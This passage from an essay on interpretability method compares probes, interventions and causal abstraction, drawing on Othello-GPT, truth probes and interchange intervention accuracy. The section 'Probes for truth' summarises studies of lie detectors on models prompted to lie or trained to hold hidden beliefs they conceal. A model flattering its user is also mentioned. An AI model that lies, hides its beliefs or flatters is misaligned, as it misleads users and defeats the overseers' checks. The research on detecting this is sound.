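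Chameleon's perfect probe score is less impressive than it looks, because walk questions and logic questions use different words and almost any direction can separate them. The probe scored at most about one standard deviation better than probes on random directions, whereas BAGEL's scored 2.65 standard deviations better. By that standard, BAGEL's probe was more informative, yet the intervention failed in BAGEL. Some of the damage the intervention did to Chameleon may also have been to its ability to give a usable answer. In the runs for which Zhang and colleagues report accuracy before the intervention, Chameleon answered only 41 to 47 per cent of the yes-or-no walk questions correctly, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

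A further set of probes used only walk questions, so differences in wording between the two tasks couldn't help them. They predicted from the whole activation whether a walk ended ahead of or behind its starting point. They were right 84.2 per cent of the time for Chameleon and 82.5 per cent for BAGEL, compared with 67 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. So both models' activations carry some information about position, even though deletion was selective in only one of the two models.

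Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite mismatch. Deleting the direction had a strong effect, but a probe along it distinguished the two kinds of question only 54.0 per cent of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5 per cent. The deletion harmed performance on questions about coloured objects but hardly affected the walk questions. The probe and the intervention therefore concerned different tasks, which weakens the evidence that their results conflict.

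A probe can also do well where the model does badly. In a model called Emu3, a probe predicted whether the walk ended ahead or behind with 90.4 per cent accuracy, but the model answered only 12 to 18 per cent of the walk questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model's failure wasn't due to a lack of decodable information. They are right, but that information may be little more than the words of the question. The probe did best at the earliest layer, before the network had done much computation, and the probe itself may have learned to combine words like "forward" and "backward".

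A failed intervention can mean that researchers chose the wrong direction. In the larger Chameleon-30B, directions computed without real images had no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the direction by passing real images through the model, deleting it lowered the score on the walks by 33.6 points and on logic by 0.4. They ran the same check on BAGEL's understanding route, and the intervention still failed.

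### When reading and steering agree

Other recent experiments have found that probes and interventions agree in some cases but not others. Many of them test steering, which adds a direction to a network's activations to push its output a certain way. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of two speech models. In Whisper, with the speaker's sex or gender as the property, the rank correlation between the two was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. In HuBERT, with the speaker's age as the property, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

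*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested three concepts in three language models and found that the best directions for reading a concept mostly weren't the best for changing it. The exception was "unknown", which bears on whether a model declines to answer. In two of the models, the probe's direction for "unknown" steered almost as strongly as the difference between average activations.

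How researchers construct a direction can matter more than how well it separates cases. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Llama 3.1 received conflicting instructions. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases achieved a score of 0.156, but steering with the average of several probes' directions achieved 0.530. The study also shows how a behavioural score can mislead. One setting scored 0.276 even though 98.3 per cent of its outputs were the same text repeated over and over. (*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap between reading and influence for a probe that separates true from false statements.)

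Researchers can combine probing with intervention by training a probe to predict the results of interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this with hidden states from models' written-out reasoning, predicting which states would succeed when patched into another run. Since states from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. These probes track something about causal influence, but they don't explain how the successful states have their effect.

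Probes are useful for deciding where to intervene because their results often agree with those of interventions, but the agreement isn't reliable enough for a good probe to replace the intervention.

### What each kind of evidence permits

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* classifies interpretability claims using a "causal ladder" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its lowest rung covers association, or whether A varies with B. The next covers intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung covers counterfactuals, or whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. For example, some language models refuse harmful requests:

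- If activations at a layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it.
- If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't say that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model.
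- If the model gave a harmful answer to one prompt, and would have refused with a certain activation changed, then the change would have prevented that answer. It might not work on other prompts.

Behavioural tests can belong to different rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. Collecting a model's answers to existing questions measures associations, while changing one word of a prompt and comparing the outputs is an intervention on the input.

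The paper argues that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about claims about activations, because researchers can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time. The argument is more convincing for claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because testing them requires knowing which change in the activations would count as recognising harm.

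Placing a claim on a rung doesn't fully specify it. Setting a unit in network B to 0 and setting it to 1 are both interventions, but they suggest opposite conclusions about whether the unit matters. The paper therefore asks researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating (the estimand), the kinds of change they made, and the rival explanations their evidence can't rule out.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on neuroscience to distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so it doesn't isolate what the silenced region does. In language models, later components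 can similarly make up in part for a deleted one. Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a part's role by stating what operation it performs and predicting which later activations should change and which should not.

Another distinction is between the roles of parts and how the parts are organised. In mice, an area on each side of the brain is active before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the end of the waiting period. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other. Network B is similar, since deleting one unit does nothing but deleting both is harmful. In each case, the difference between disrupting one part and disrupting both is evidence of a backup.

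### Can different quantities have one target?

According to premise 1, methods share a target only if their results are about the same property or process. Behavioural tests, probes and interventions estimate different quantities, so they may seem to have different targets.

A mercury thermometer measures temperature from the length of a column of liquid, a thermocouple from a voltage, and an infrared thermometer from radiation. All three measure the same property, because physicists know how each quantity depends on temperature. Physicists also know when to expect the readings to disagree. For example, an infrared thermometer can read too low when pointed at hot polished metal, which gives off little radiation for its temperature.

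If a result is "about" the quantity that a method estimates, premise 1 implies that even the thermometers have different targets, as do a linear probe and a more flexible one. If it is about whatever that quantity is evidence for, premise 1 is reasonable, but methods that estimate different quantities may still have the same target.

Network B shows how different quantities can be evidence for the same thing. It computes XOR twice and combines the results with OR. From that description, we can work out that the probe will be perfect, that deleting one unit will be harmless, and that swapping values will give the predicted output for 12 of 16 pairs. These results conflict only if we treat each one as a complete answer to whether the unit matters.

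Unlike physicists with thermometers, researchers have no established theory that predicts, for a new network, whether a direction that a probe can read will also affect the output. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BAGEL's understanding route does contain spatial information, but in a form entangled with the model's general abilities. If so, the probe and the intervention may both be evidence about that information, and the failed intervention is evidence of how the model stores it. Alternatively, the probe may have detected only the difference in wording between walk questions and logic questions, which psychologists would call a problem of construct validity. Researchers could test this by rewriting both kinds of question with the same vocabulary. If the direction no longer separated them, the original probe would be poor evidence that the direction carried spatial information.

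## Representation as the common target

The doubt about BAGEL was whether one direction in its activations carries spatial information. Researchers can investigate that without any view about what cognition is. This is a reason to question premise 2, the claim that cognition is the only candidate broad enough to cover behavioural methods, probes and mechanistic interpretability. An obvious alternative is that all three are ways of investigating what a network represents. If some state of Llama 2 represents Popper's birth year as 1902, the model should answer "1902", a probe should be able to decode 1902 from the state, and changing the state should change the answer.

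### Carrying information and using it

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation. In that sense the proposal is trivial, because everything that a probe reads or an intervention changes is an activation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed stricter conditions for saying that a language model's activations represent a property of its input, such as whether a noun is plural:

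- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

One way to measure information is by how much a state reduces uncertainty. If *R* is the internal state and *z* is the property, the mutual information between them is:

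> *I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*)

Here *H*(*z*) is the uncertainty about *z*, in bits, and *H*(*z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *R*. In network A, *x*₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the uncertainty about it is 1 bit. The hidden unit that copies *x*₂ removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit. But that unit never affects the output, so it fails the use condition. The added unit that always holds 1 carries 0 bits about either input, even though setting it to 0 ruins the output. Neither unit represents an input by Harding's conditions. A researcher would need interventions to rule out the copying unit and a probe to rule out the constant one.

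Mutual information is an average over many inputs, so a state can carry information about a property and still be wrong about it on some inputs. Suppose a state matches a yes-or-no property 90 per cent of the time, with both answers equally common and both kinds of mismatch equally common. It carries about 0.53 bits of information about the property, and may be wrong the other 10 per cent of the time. On Dretske's stricter notion of information, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if a state had to carry information in this sense whenever it represented something, misrepresentation would be impossible.

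A mismatch between a state and a property doesn't alone show that the state misrepresents that property, because it might correctly represent a different one. The case for an error is stronger if the model's output contains a corresponding error. Heinzerling and Inui produced something like this artificially when they shifted Llama 2's activations and the model gave Popper's birth year as 1929.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) drops the misrepresentation condition. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if she misaligns its compass, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else. Accuracy and inaccuracy therefore don't explain success and failure by themselves. That is correct, but Harding's condition only requires that error be possible. Without that condition, we can't easily distinguish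 a state that is sometimes wrong about one property from a state that is always right about a similar one.

Yetman also objects that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time, whereas a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two places in the city. Yetman therefore requires the information to help produce robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances. This demands more evidence, but it makes a claim of representation more useful, because we can then expect the same state to matter in tasks nobody has tried.

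Theories of mental content also give a reason to think that probes and interventions provide evidence about the same thing. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* observes that most of these theories rely on information (what in the world causes a state), use (what the state causes), or both. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often fails to determine what a state is about, so philosophers increasingly combine the two. On a combined theory, a probe and an intervention supply different parts of the evidence for a single claim about content.

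### The Othello board

The best example of the three methods working together is a small network that plays the board game Othello, which Yetman discusses in detail. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on millions of lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board, and 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. When they retrained it with a quarter of the possible games left out and tested it on the full range, 99.98 per cent of its moves were still legal, so it could hardly have been looking up games it had seen.

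Neel Nanda and colleagues later trained a linear probe on the same network's activations to classify each square as holding the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When they added a vector that flipped one piece from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. All three methods therefore support the claim that the network represents the state of the board and uses it to predict moves. They also found an exception late in the game, when the network often computes a move before it computes the state of the board, probably because nearly every empty square is then a legal move.

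Yetman uses such cases to argue that representations explain part of what language models do. The main rival view is that the models are enormous look-up tables, perhaps with some randomness in what they retrieve. Against this view, Yetman also cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a language model sixty examples pairing colour codes with colour names and then tested it on codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the experimenters had paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the pairings, so that every code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent on these pairings, which it had probably never seen.

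These results are good evidence against a simple look-up table but weaker evidence for representation, because a system can work without either. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who has to collect her children from school by an unfamiliar route. If she arrives, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. If she fails, she may still have had a map but been stopped by roadworks. Yetman concludes that behaviour alone never settles whether a system has a representation. The Othello case is convincing because of the probe and the intervention. The colour experiment has neither, so it is less conclusive.

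Yetman also considers a more flexible version of the look-up view, in which a table groups similar inputs and gives every input in a group the same answer. A translation program of this kind might group "kitty" with "kitten" because they share pairs of letters, and so could translate a new word. Yetman replies that the groups are representations of features of the input. This may be right, but it makes the look-up view harder to state and the claim that models have representations less surprising.

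If premise 2 means that nothing except cognition could be a common target, the Othello network is a counterexample. A defender could make the weaker claim that nothing else is a target of every behavioural test, probe and intervention. Representation doesn't meet that standard, because a network can pass a test without representing what the test is about. But cognition may not meet it either, since a network can also pass by looking up the answer.

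### What would make a representation a belief

The Othello network has a simple task, and we know what its board should look like. It is harder to say when a language model represents something as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, begin with how economists measure human beliefs. You can ask someone for her confidence *x* in a claim and promise to pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If her real confidence is *p*, she expects to receive:

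> *p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²)

This is highest when *x* = *p*, so she does best by being honest. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little besides producing text for their behaviour to reveal stable beliefs. Models that use tools and carry out long tasks now offer more behaviour to study, but the problem of payment remains.

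Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They give four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about claims the model should have right, such as settled facts that its training data covers.
2. Coherence means that the state fits together across related sentences. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup".
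3. Uniformity means that one way of decoding the state works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
4. Use means that the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief. Suppose it is raining and a user asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an intervention makes the model mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, it might recommend the newspaper.

Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information condition. Herrmann and Levinstein think her misrepresentation condition adds nothing here, because a state that marks sentences as true can obviously mark the wrong ones. Their coherence and uniformity conditions are new. They admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers could not easily decode.

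| Condition | Behavioural test | Probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information or accuracy | Shows what the model gets right, not which state is responsible | Main test | Doesn't measure it |
| Possible misrepresentation | Finds errors | Shows whether the state matches the error | Can create a false state and check whether the answer follows |
| Coherence | Shows whether answers are consistent | Main test, on negated, combined and reworded sentences | Can check whether changing one belief changes related answers |
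| Uniformity | Can't show whether one state lies behind the answers | Main test, on subjects absent from its training | Can check whether one direction works across subjects |
| Use | Shows what behaviour there is to explain | Doesn't test it | Main test |

No column is enough by itself, for the same reason that neither a probe nor an intervention alone was enough to assess the units in network A. Interventions also depend on behavioural measures, because someone has to observe how the model's behaviour changes.

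It is especially hard to test whether a network uses its beliefs. To check whether it uses its representation of a plural noun, a researcher can change the representation to singular and see whether "are" becomes "is". There is no comparable rule for beliefs, because their effects depend on other factors, such as goals. True beliefs help someone whether they want to inform you or deceive you.

### Probes for truth

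Several groups have trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. Early on, each group relied mainly on one of the four requirements. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on sentences labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels and looked for a direction in the activations whose readings were consistent, for example between a claim and its denial. Both groups reported promising results.

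In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested these methods on negated sentences. According to Yetman, probes on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters classified between 72.2 and 97.3 per cent of statements correctly across six of Azaria and Mitchell's datasets. Those datasets contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein report that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once negations were added, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Burns's method was also fragile under negation.

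In any set of sentences that researchers can label with confidence, truth will overlap to some extent with other properties. Settled facts are true, but they are also easy to check online, and most Westerners believe them. A probe can learn any of these properties and score equally well. Requiring consistency between a claim and its denial doesn't exclude every alternative. "True in the world of this novel" also meets that requirement, because if a claim holds in the novel, its denial doesn't.

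Yetman thinks that such failures are less serious than they look. If a probe has found a property that correlates with truth, the activations still carry information about truth indirectly, just as early visual areas of the brain carry information about objects by responding to patterns on the retina. This supports the claim that the activations carry some information about truth, at least for sentences like those in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model represents those sentences as true. To do that, the model would have to use the state as one uses a belief, including when a sentence is true but lacks the other property, or has that property but is false.

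Marks and Tegmark came closer to testing this. They asked models whether statements were true, and changed the activations along candidate truth directions to see whether the answers got worse. They found that the direction could differ between closely related groups of sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models track the truth of various kinds of statement without a single feature for truth in general. If true, this would count against uniformity and, to some extent, coherence.

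Probes have improved since then, but recent tests have also become harder. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated four lie detectors. Two were probes on activations, one used the probabilities a model assigns to its words, and one used another model's judgement of its written reasoning. When prompts led models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. On those, the probes and the detector based on word probabilities did much worse. Only the judge of written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5.

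Cooney points out that part of that advantage comes from the study's design. The study verified that a model held a hidden belief by finding it in the model's written reasoning, which favours a detector that reads the same reasoning. The probes may have missed real beliefs, or the reasoning may express something that the model doesn't encode the way it encodes ordinary facts. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

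*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models asked to adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. The test was whether the probes flagged the falsehoods or followed the persona's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the prompt asked for a persona. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may well need to represent what is true according to that character, and a probe could follow this consistent property instead of actual truth.

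These results are strong evidence against treating a truth probe's output as a model's belief. They are weaker evidence against models having beliefs at all, because a failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent. So far, the evidence that a behavioural test, a probe and an intervention all pick out the same state is much better for the position of an Othello piece than for a language model's beliefs about the world.

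### Goals, suppositions and thought logs

Belief is only one of the attitudes that help explain what a system does. Someone can believe that a war has begun, want one to begin, or suppose that one has begun in order to work out what would follow. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes because each relates a person to a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers proposes that interpretability researchers look for such attitudes in AI systems, a project he calls propositional interpretability.

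Finding out which concepts are active would not be enough, because *kill* and *humans* are active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition would not show whether the system holds it as a goal or a prediction. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square would win, and then the goal of making that move.

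He finds that every existing method falls well short of this:

- Causal tracing and editing can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advise tourists accordingly. But the edited model may not name the tower when a prompt begins with Rome, which suggests that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the fact. It also handles only one fact at a time.
- A probe needs labelled examples. Researchers know where the pieces are on an Othello board, but to train a probe for goals they would need some independent way to know a network's goals.
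- Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to redescribe activations using a small number of active units, can find features that nobody was looking for. Most of these seem to be concepts at best. A unit that is active when a model flatters its user need not be a concept of flattery, because one can flatter without having that concept.
- A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it is often inaccurate about why the model gave an answer, and it leaves a great deal out.

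Some work narrows the gap between concepts and propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes could decode propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This method can decode many propositions without a separate probe for each, but only propositions of a form chosen in advance.

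Two methods could find the same proposition in a system but different attitudes towards it, which is a difficulty for the idea of a common target. A behavioural test may reveal what the system tries to bring about, while a probe reveals what it represents as already the case. The methods would then be detecting different states, so they would not share a target by the standard of premise 1. An intervention could help tell these states apart. If a state is a belief that the door is open, the effect of changing it on a robot's behaviour should depend on whether the robot wants to leave or stay. If it is a goal that the door be open, the robot should try to open the door.

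Content may also depend on more than the network. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that a different chemical fills its rivers and seas. People there use the word "water" for that chemical, so their word means something different from ours even if nothing in our heads differs. Chalmers suggests that researchers could include facts about the environment in the evidence, or settle for narrower content such as "the clear liquid around here". The second option is good enough for most predictions about a model's behaviour.

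### Thermostats and labels

Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by allowing attitudes that don't require a mind. In this broad sense, even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. A thermostat also seems to meet Yetman's conditions, since its metal strip carries information about the temperature, which the thermostat uses to keep a room reliably warm. That makes representation too common to distinguish cognition, so people who include it in their definition of cognition, such as Adams and Aizawa, have to add further requirements.

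Premise 2 doesn't require a mark of the cognitive, however. Thermometers share a target even though nearly everything has a temperature. The main problem with such a broad notion is that it supports little projection from one case to another. Learning that a thermostat and a language model both represent something gives us little reason to expect anything else about one to hold for the other. Even within networks, a discovery about how one of them stores an Othello board may not apply to how birth years are stored. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a network may contain several formats of representation, and that different parts of it may do the representing. If so, methods can share a target in one network even if "neural network representation" is not a general kind.

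A more difficult objection is that researchers choose the labels. Li and colleagues labelled the Othello pieces "black" and "white", and only non-linear probes could decode them. Nanda's linear probe worked with the labels "mine" and "yours". The two sets of labels carry the same information if you know whose turn it is. The experiments give some reason to prefer "mine" and "yours", because the network's activations encode that distinction in a simpler form and interventions on it work. But that simplicity depends partly on the use of a linear probe, so it isn't obvious that the network represents one distinction and not the other.

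With sparse autoencoders the choice is less constrained. In a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Harding's work offers a check for when labels overlap. If an intervention is meant to change a representation of tense, probes for other properties, such as number, should give roughly the same readings. When they don't, the same activations may carry several contents, and the researcher can't yet say which changed the output. The check covers only the properties researchers have thought to test.

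The remaining objection is that some cognitive science, such as ecological psychology, does not use representation. Yetman accepts that reflexes and feedback loops can guide behaviour without representation, but regards representation's role in language, reasoning and abstract problem-solving as reasonably uncontroversial. Even if that were wrong, representation could still be a common target for interpretability methods, but drawing conclusions about a network's cognition from what it represents would require a further argument.

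Some behaviour of language models may not involve the expected representation either. BERT seemed good at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues showed that it relied partly on the rule of thumb that a conclusion follows if all its words appear in the premise. It did badly on sentences where this rule fails. If BERT passed a behavioural test by using the rule, and a probe could decode whether the conclusion really followed, the test and the probe would have different targets.

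### The level between training and behaviour

In the 2026 preprint *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that existing accounts misdescribe the level at which representations operate. Kelly uses Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the hardware that runs them. Calling language models pattern-matching engines accurately describes the problem, which is to predict the next token, but it doesn't explain what training produced.

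According to Kelly, three accounts of a model lack the same middle level. The first describes the model as a predictor of sequences and omits its internal organisation. The second describes circuits, groups of components that perform particular operations, but doesn't explain how they combine into a whole system. The third attributes something like cognition to the model based on its behaviour, but doesn't identify the mechanism that produces it. These accounts correspond roughly to the training objective, the results of interventions and the results of behavioural tests, and Kelly thinks they describe one object from different directions.

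Kelly proposes to call language models systems of "representational compression". To predict text well, a model has to encode the distinctions and relations that the text expresses in a form much smaller than the text. It does not keep the links between claims and the evidence for them, so its output can look like a well-supported claim without having been produced from the support. A full theory would have to explain four things:

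1. Why predicting text leads to such rich representations.
2. How local mechanisms combine to produce the behaviour of the whole system.
3. When and how representations affect outputs.
4. Why some structures appear suddenly during training.

Kelly doesn't claim to have that theory. Researchers would need the third item in particular to predict when a probe and an intervention will agree.

The weakest part of the argument is its account of why representations must appear. Kelly relies on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a system can cope with a varied environment only if it has enough internal variety. A big enough look-up table has that variety, so the law doesn't show that a model must represent anything. The argument from compression is better because it rules out a table of that size, but ordinary file-compression programs exploit regularities without representing what the text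 is about. Kelly says that representational compression is different, and supports the claim with experiments on models' internal features.

Kelly writes that truth directions transfer between datasets, and that this confirms they encode truth itself and not a superficial correlate. That claim is too strong, because the failures with negated sentences, hidden beliefs and personas show that transfer between some datasets isn't enough to confirm it. Kelly's other evidence doesn't depend on truth directions. It includes a group of 26 components in the language model GPT-2 Small that together predict "Mary" as the next word after "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bottle of milk to". To describe what that group does, one has to say what each component passes on and what the next one does with it.

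## Algorithm as the common target

To explain how those 26 components of GPT-2 Small predict "Mary", a researcher has to say what happens in what order. Such an explanation describes an algorithm, a procedure that turns an input into an output in definite steps. Perhaps behavioural methods, probes and interventions all provide evidence about the algorithm a network runs.

A teacher who sees a child write that 27 + 15 = 32 and 47 + 38 = 75 can infer that the child is probably adding column by column and forgetting to carry. If a network made the same errors, that would be evidence that it follows the same procedure. In a network that adds correctly, researchers could probe the activations for the carried digit, and they could intervene to change that digit and check whether the tens column changes too. The results from behaviour, probing and intervention would all be about the carrying step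 in column addition.

Algorithm is also a broader candidate than representation. A network that passes a test by a rule of thumb, or by looking up the answer, still follows some procedure, even if it doesn't represent what the test is about. But it may be too easy to find an algorithm in a network.

### Swapping one sum for another

A network that adds three digits might add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. Both procedures always give the same total, so we can't tell from correct answers which one the network uses.

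Researchers try to settle such questions with causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple algorithm correctly predicts what a network does under matching interventions on both. To match interventions, they need an alignment map between parts or patterns of the network and variables of the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines the strictest version of this map, in which each variable has its own group of units, no groups overlap, and some units may be left over.

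Imagine a network C with two hidden units. The first holds the sum of the first two digits, the second holds the third digit, and the output adds the two units. To test whether left-first is a causal abstraction of network C, we align its intermediate sum with the first unit and proceed as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as 1, 2, 3, and a source input, such as 5, 1, 4.
2. Run left-first on the source. Its intermediate sum is 5 + 1 = 6.
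3. Run left-first on the base, but replace the intermediate sum with 6. The total is 6 + 3 = 9.
4. Run the network on the source and record the value of its first unit, which is 6.
5. Run the network on the base, but set its first unit to 6. The output is 6 + 3 = 9.

The algorithm predicted the network's output correctly. Steps 4 and 5 are an interchange intervention, because they give part of the network the value it would have had on another input. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

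> IIA = the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of base and source. Left-first predicts the output for every pair, so its IIA is 100 per cent. For the same two inputs, right-first predicts 1 + (1 + 4) = 6, but if we align its intermediate sum with the second unit, the network's output is 3 + 4 = 7. The prediction matches the output only when the base and the source have the same second digit, which gives an IIA of 10 per cent. Swapping the first unit or both units instead does not raise the IIA.

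This test can therefore distinguish algorithms that ordinary behavioural tests can't. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small logical network that gives the correct output for all four inputs but has an IIA of 81.25 per cent, because 6 of the 32 possible swaps produce the wrong output. A training update then raised its IIA to 100 per cent without changing its behaviour.

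### When two algorithms both pass

Large networks seldom keep each variable in its own unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore allows the alignment map to rotate a layer's activations. The researcher expresses the activations in new coordinates, swaps one or more of those coordinates, and converts the result back before the network continues. The rotation is trained to give the highest IIA.

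This flexibility causes a problem even in a simple case. Suppose network D has three hidden units that copy the three digits, and an output that adds them all at once. We can re-express its activations as the sum of the first two digits, the difference between them, and the third digit. For the base input 1, 2, 3, these coordinates are 3, −1 and 3. If we replace the first coordinate with 6 and convert back, the units hold 2.5, 3.5 and 3, and the output is 9, the same as left-first would give. The outputs match in this way for every pair of inputs, so left-first has an IIA of 100 per cent.

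But right-first also passes if we use the sum and difference of the last two digits instead. Both algorithms pass perfectly with a simple rotation and some rescaling, even though network D adds its digits in a single step and has no intermediate sum.

The definition allows both left-first and right-first to be faithful interpretations of network D, each under a different alignment. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, says that researchers may call an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network "relative to a particular *alignment*". It would be a mistake to say, without specifying the alignment, that network D adds the first two digits first.

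### Counting the explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigated how common this problem is, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, as network B does. The paper looked for explanations in two ways.

Researchers first searched a neural network that computes XOR for circuits, which are subsets of its units and connections. They tested each possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking whether it still computed XOR. 85 circuits did so perfectly. The researchers then tried to interpret every unit in each of these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

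Méloux and colleagues began their second search with algorithms. The network was deep enough to run 56 algorithms that compute XOR with AND, OR and negation. They tested two of these and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm. Together, the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, and most of them contradicted one another.

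An example shows how there can be so many interpretations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count activations above 0.2 as 1, and AND if we count only those above 0.6. Either may be consistent with the interpretations of the other units. It would be more accurate to say that the activation rises with the number of 1s, but the search allowed only logic gates. Some of the 45,000 explanations may therefore come from forcing continuous activations into two values. This doesn't explain the 159 alignments as easily, because those had to predict the effects of interventions.

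Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. This is reasonable for claims about where a computation happens, but it doesn't cast doubt on the algorithm itself.

As the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are underestimates, partly because the researchers left out the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

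A network with five units per layer has far more capacity than it needs for XOR, so a harder task might leave less room for rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell, although it stopped falling clearly after four gates. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models could differ from their small networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away at a larger scale should show why.

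### Any algorithm at all

The alignments in network D were rotations, but causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if an alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets these conditions:

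1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could in principle number them. This is true of strings of text.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
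5. The network solves the task.

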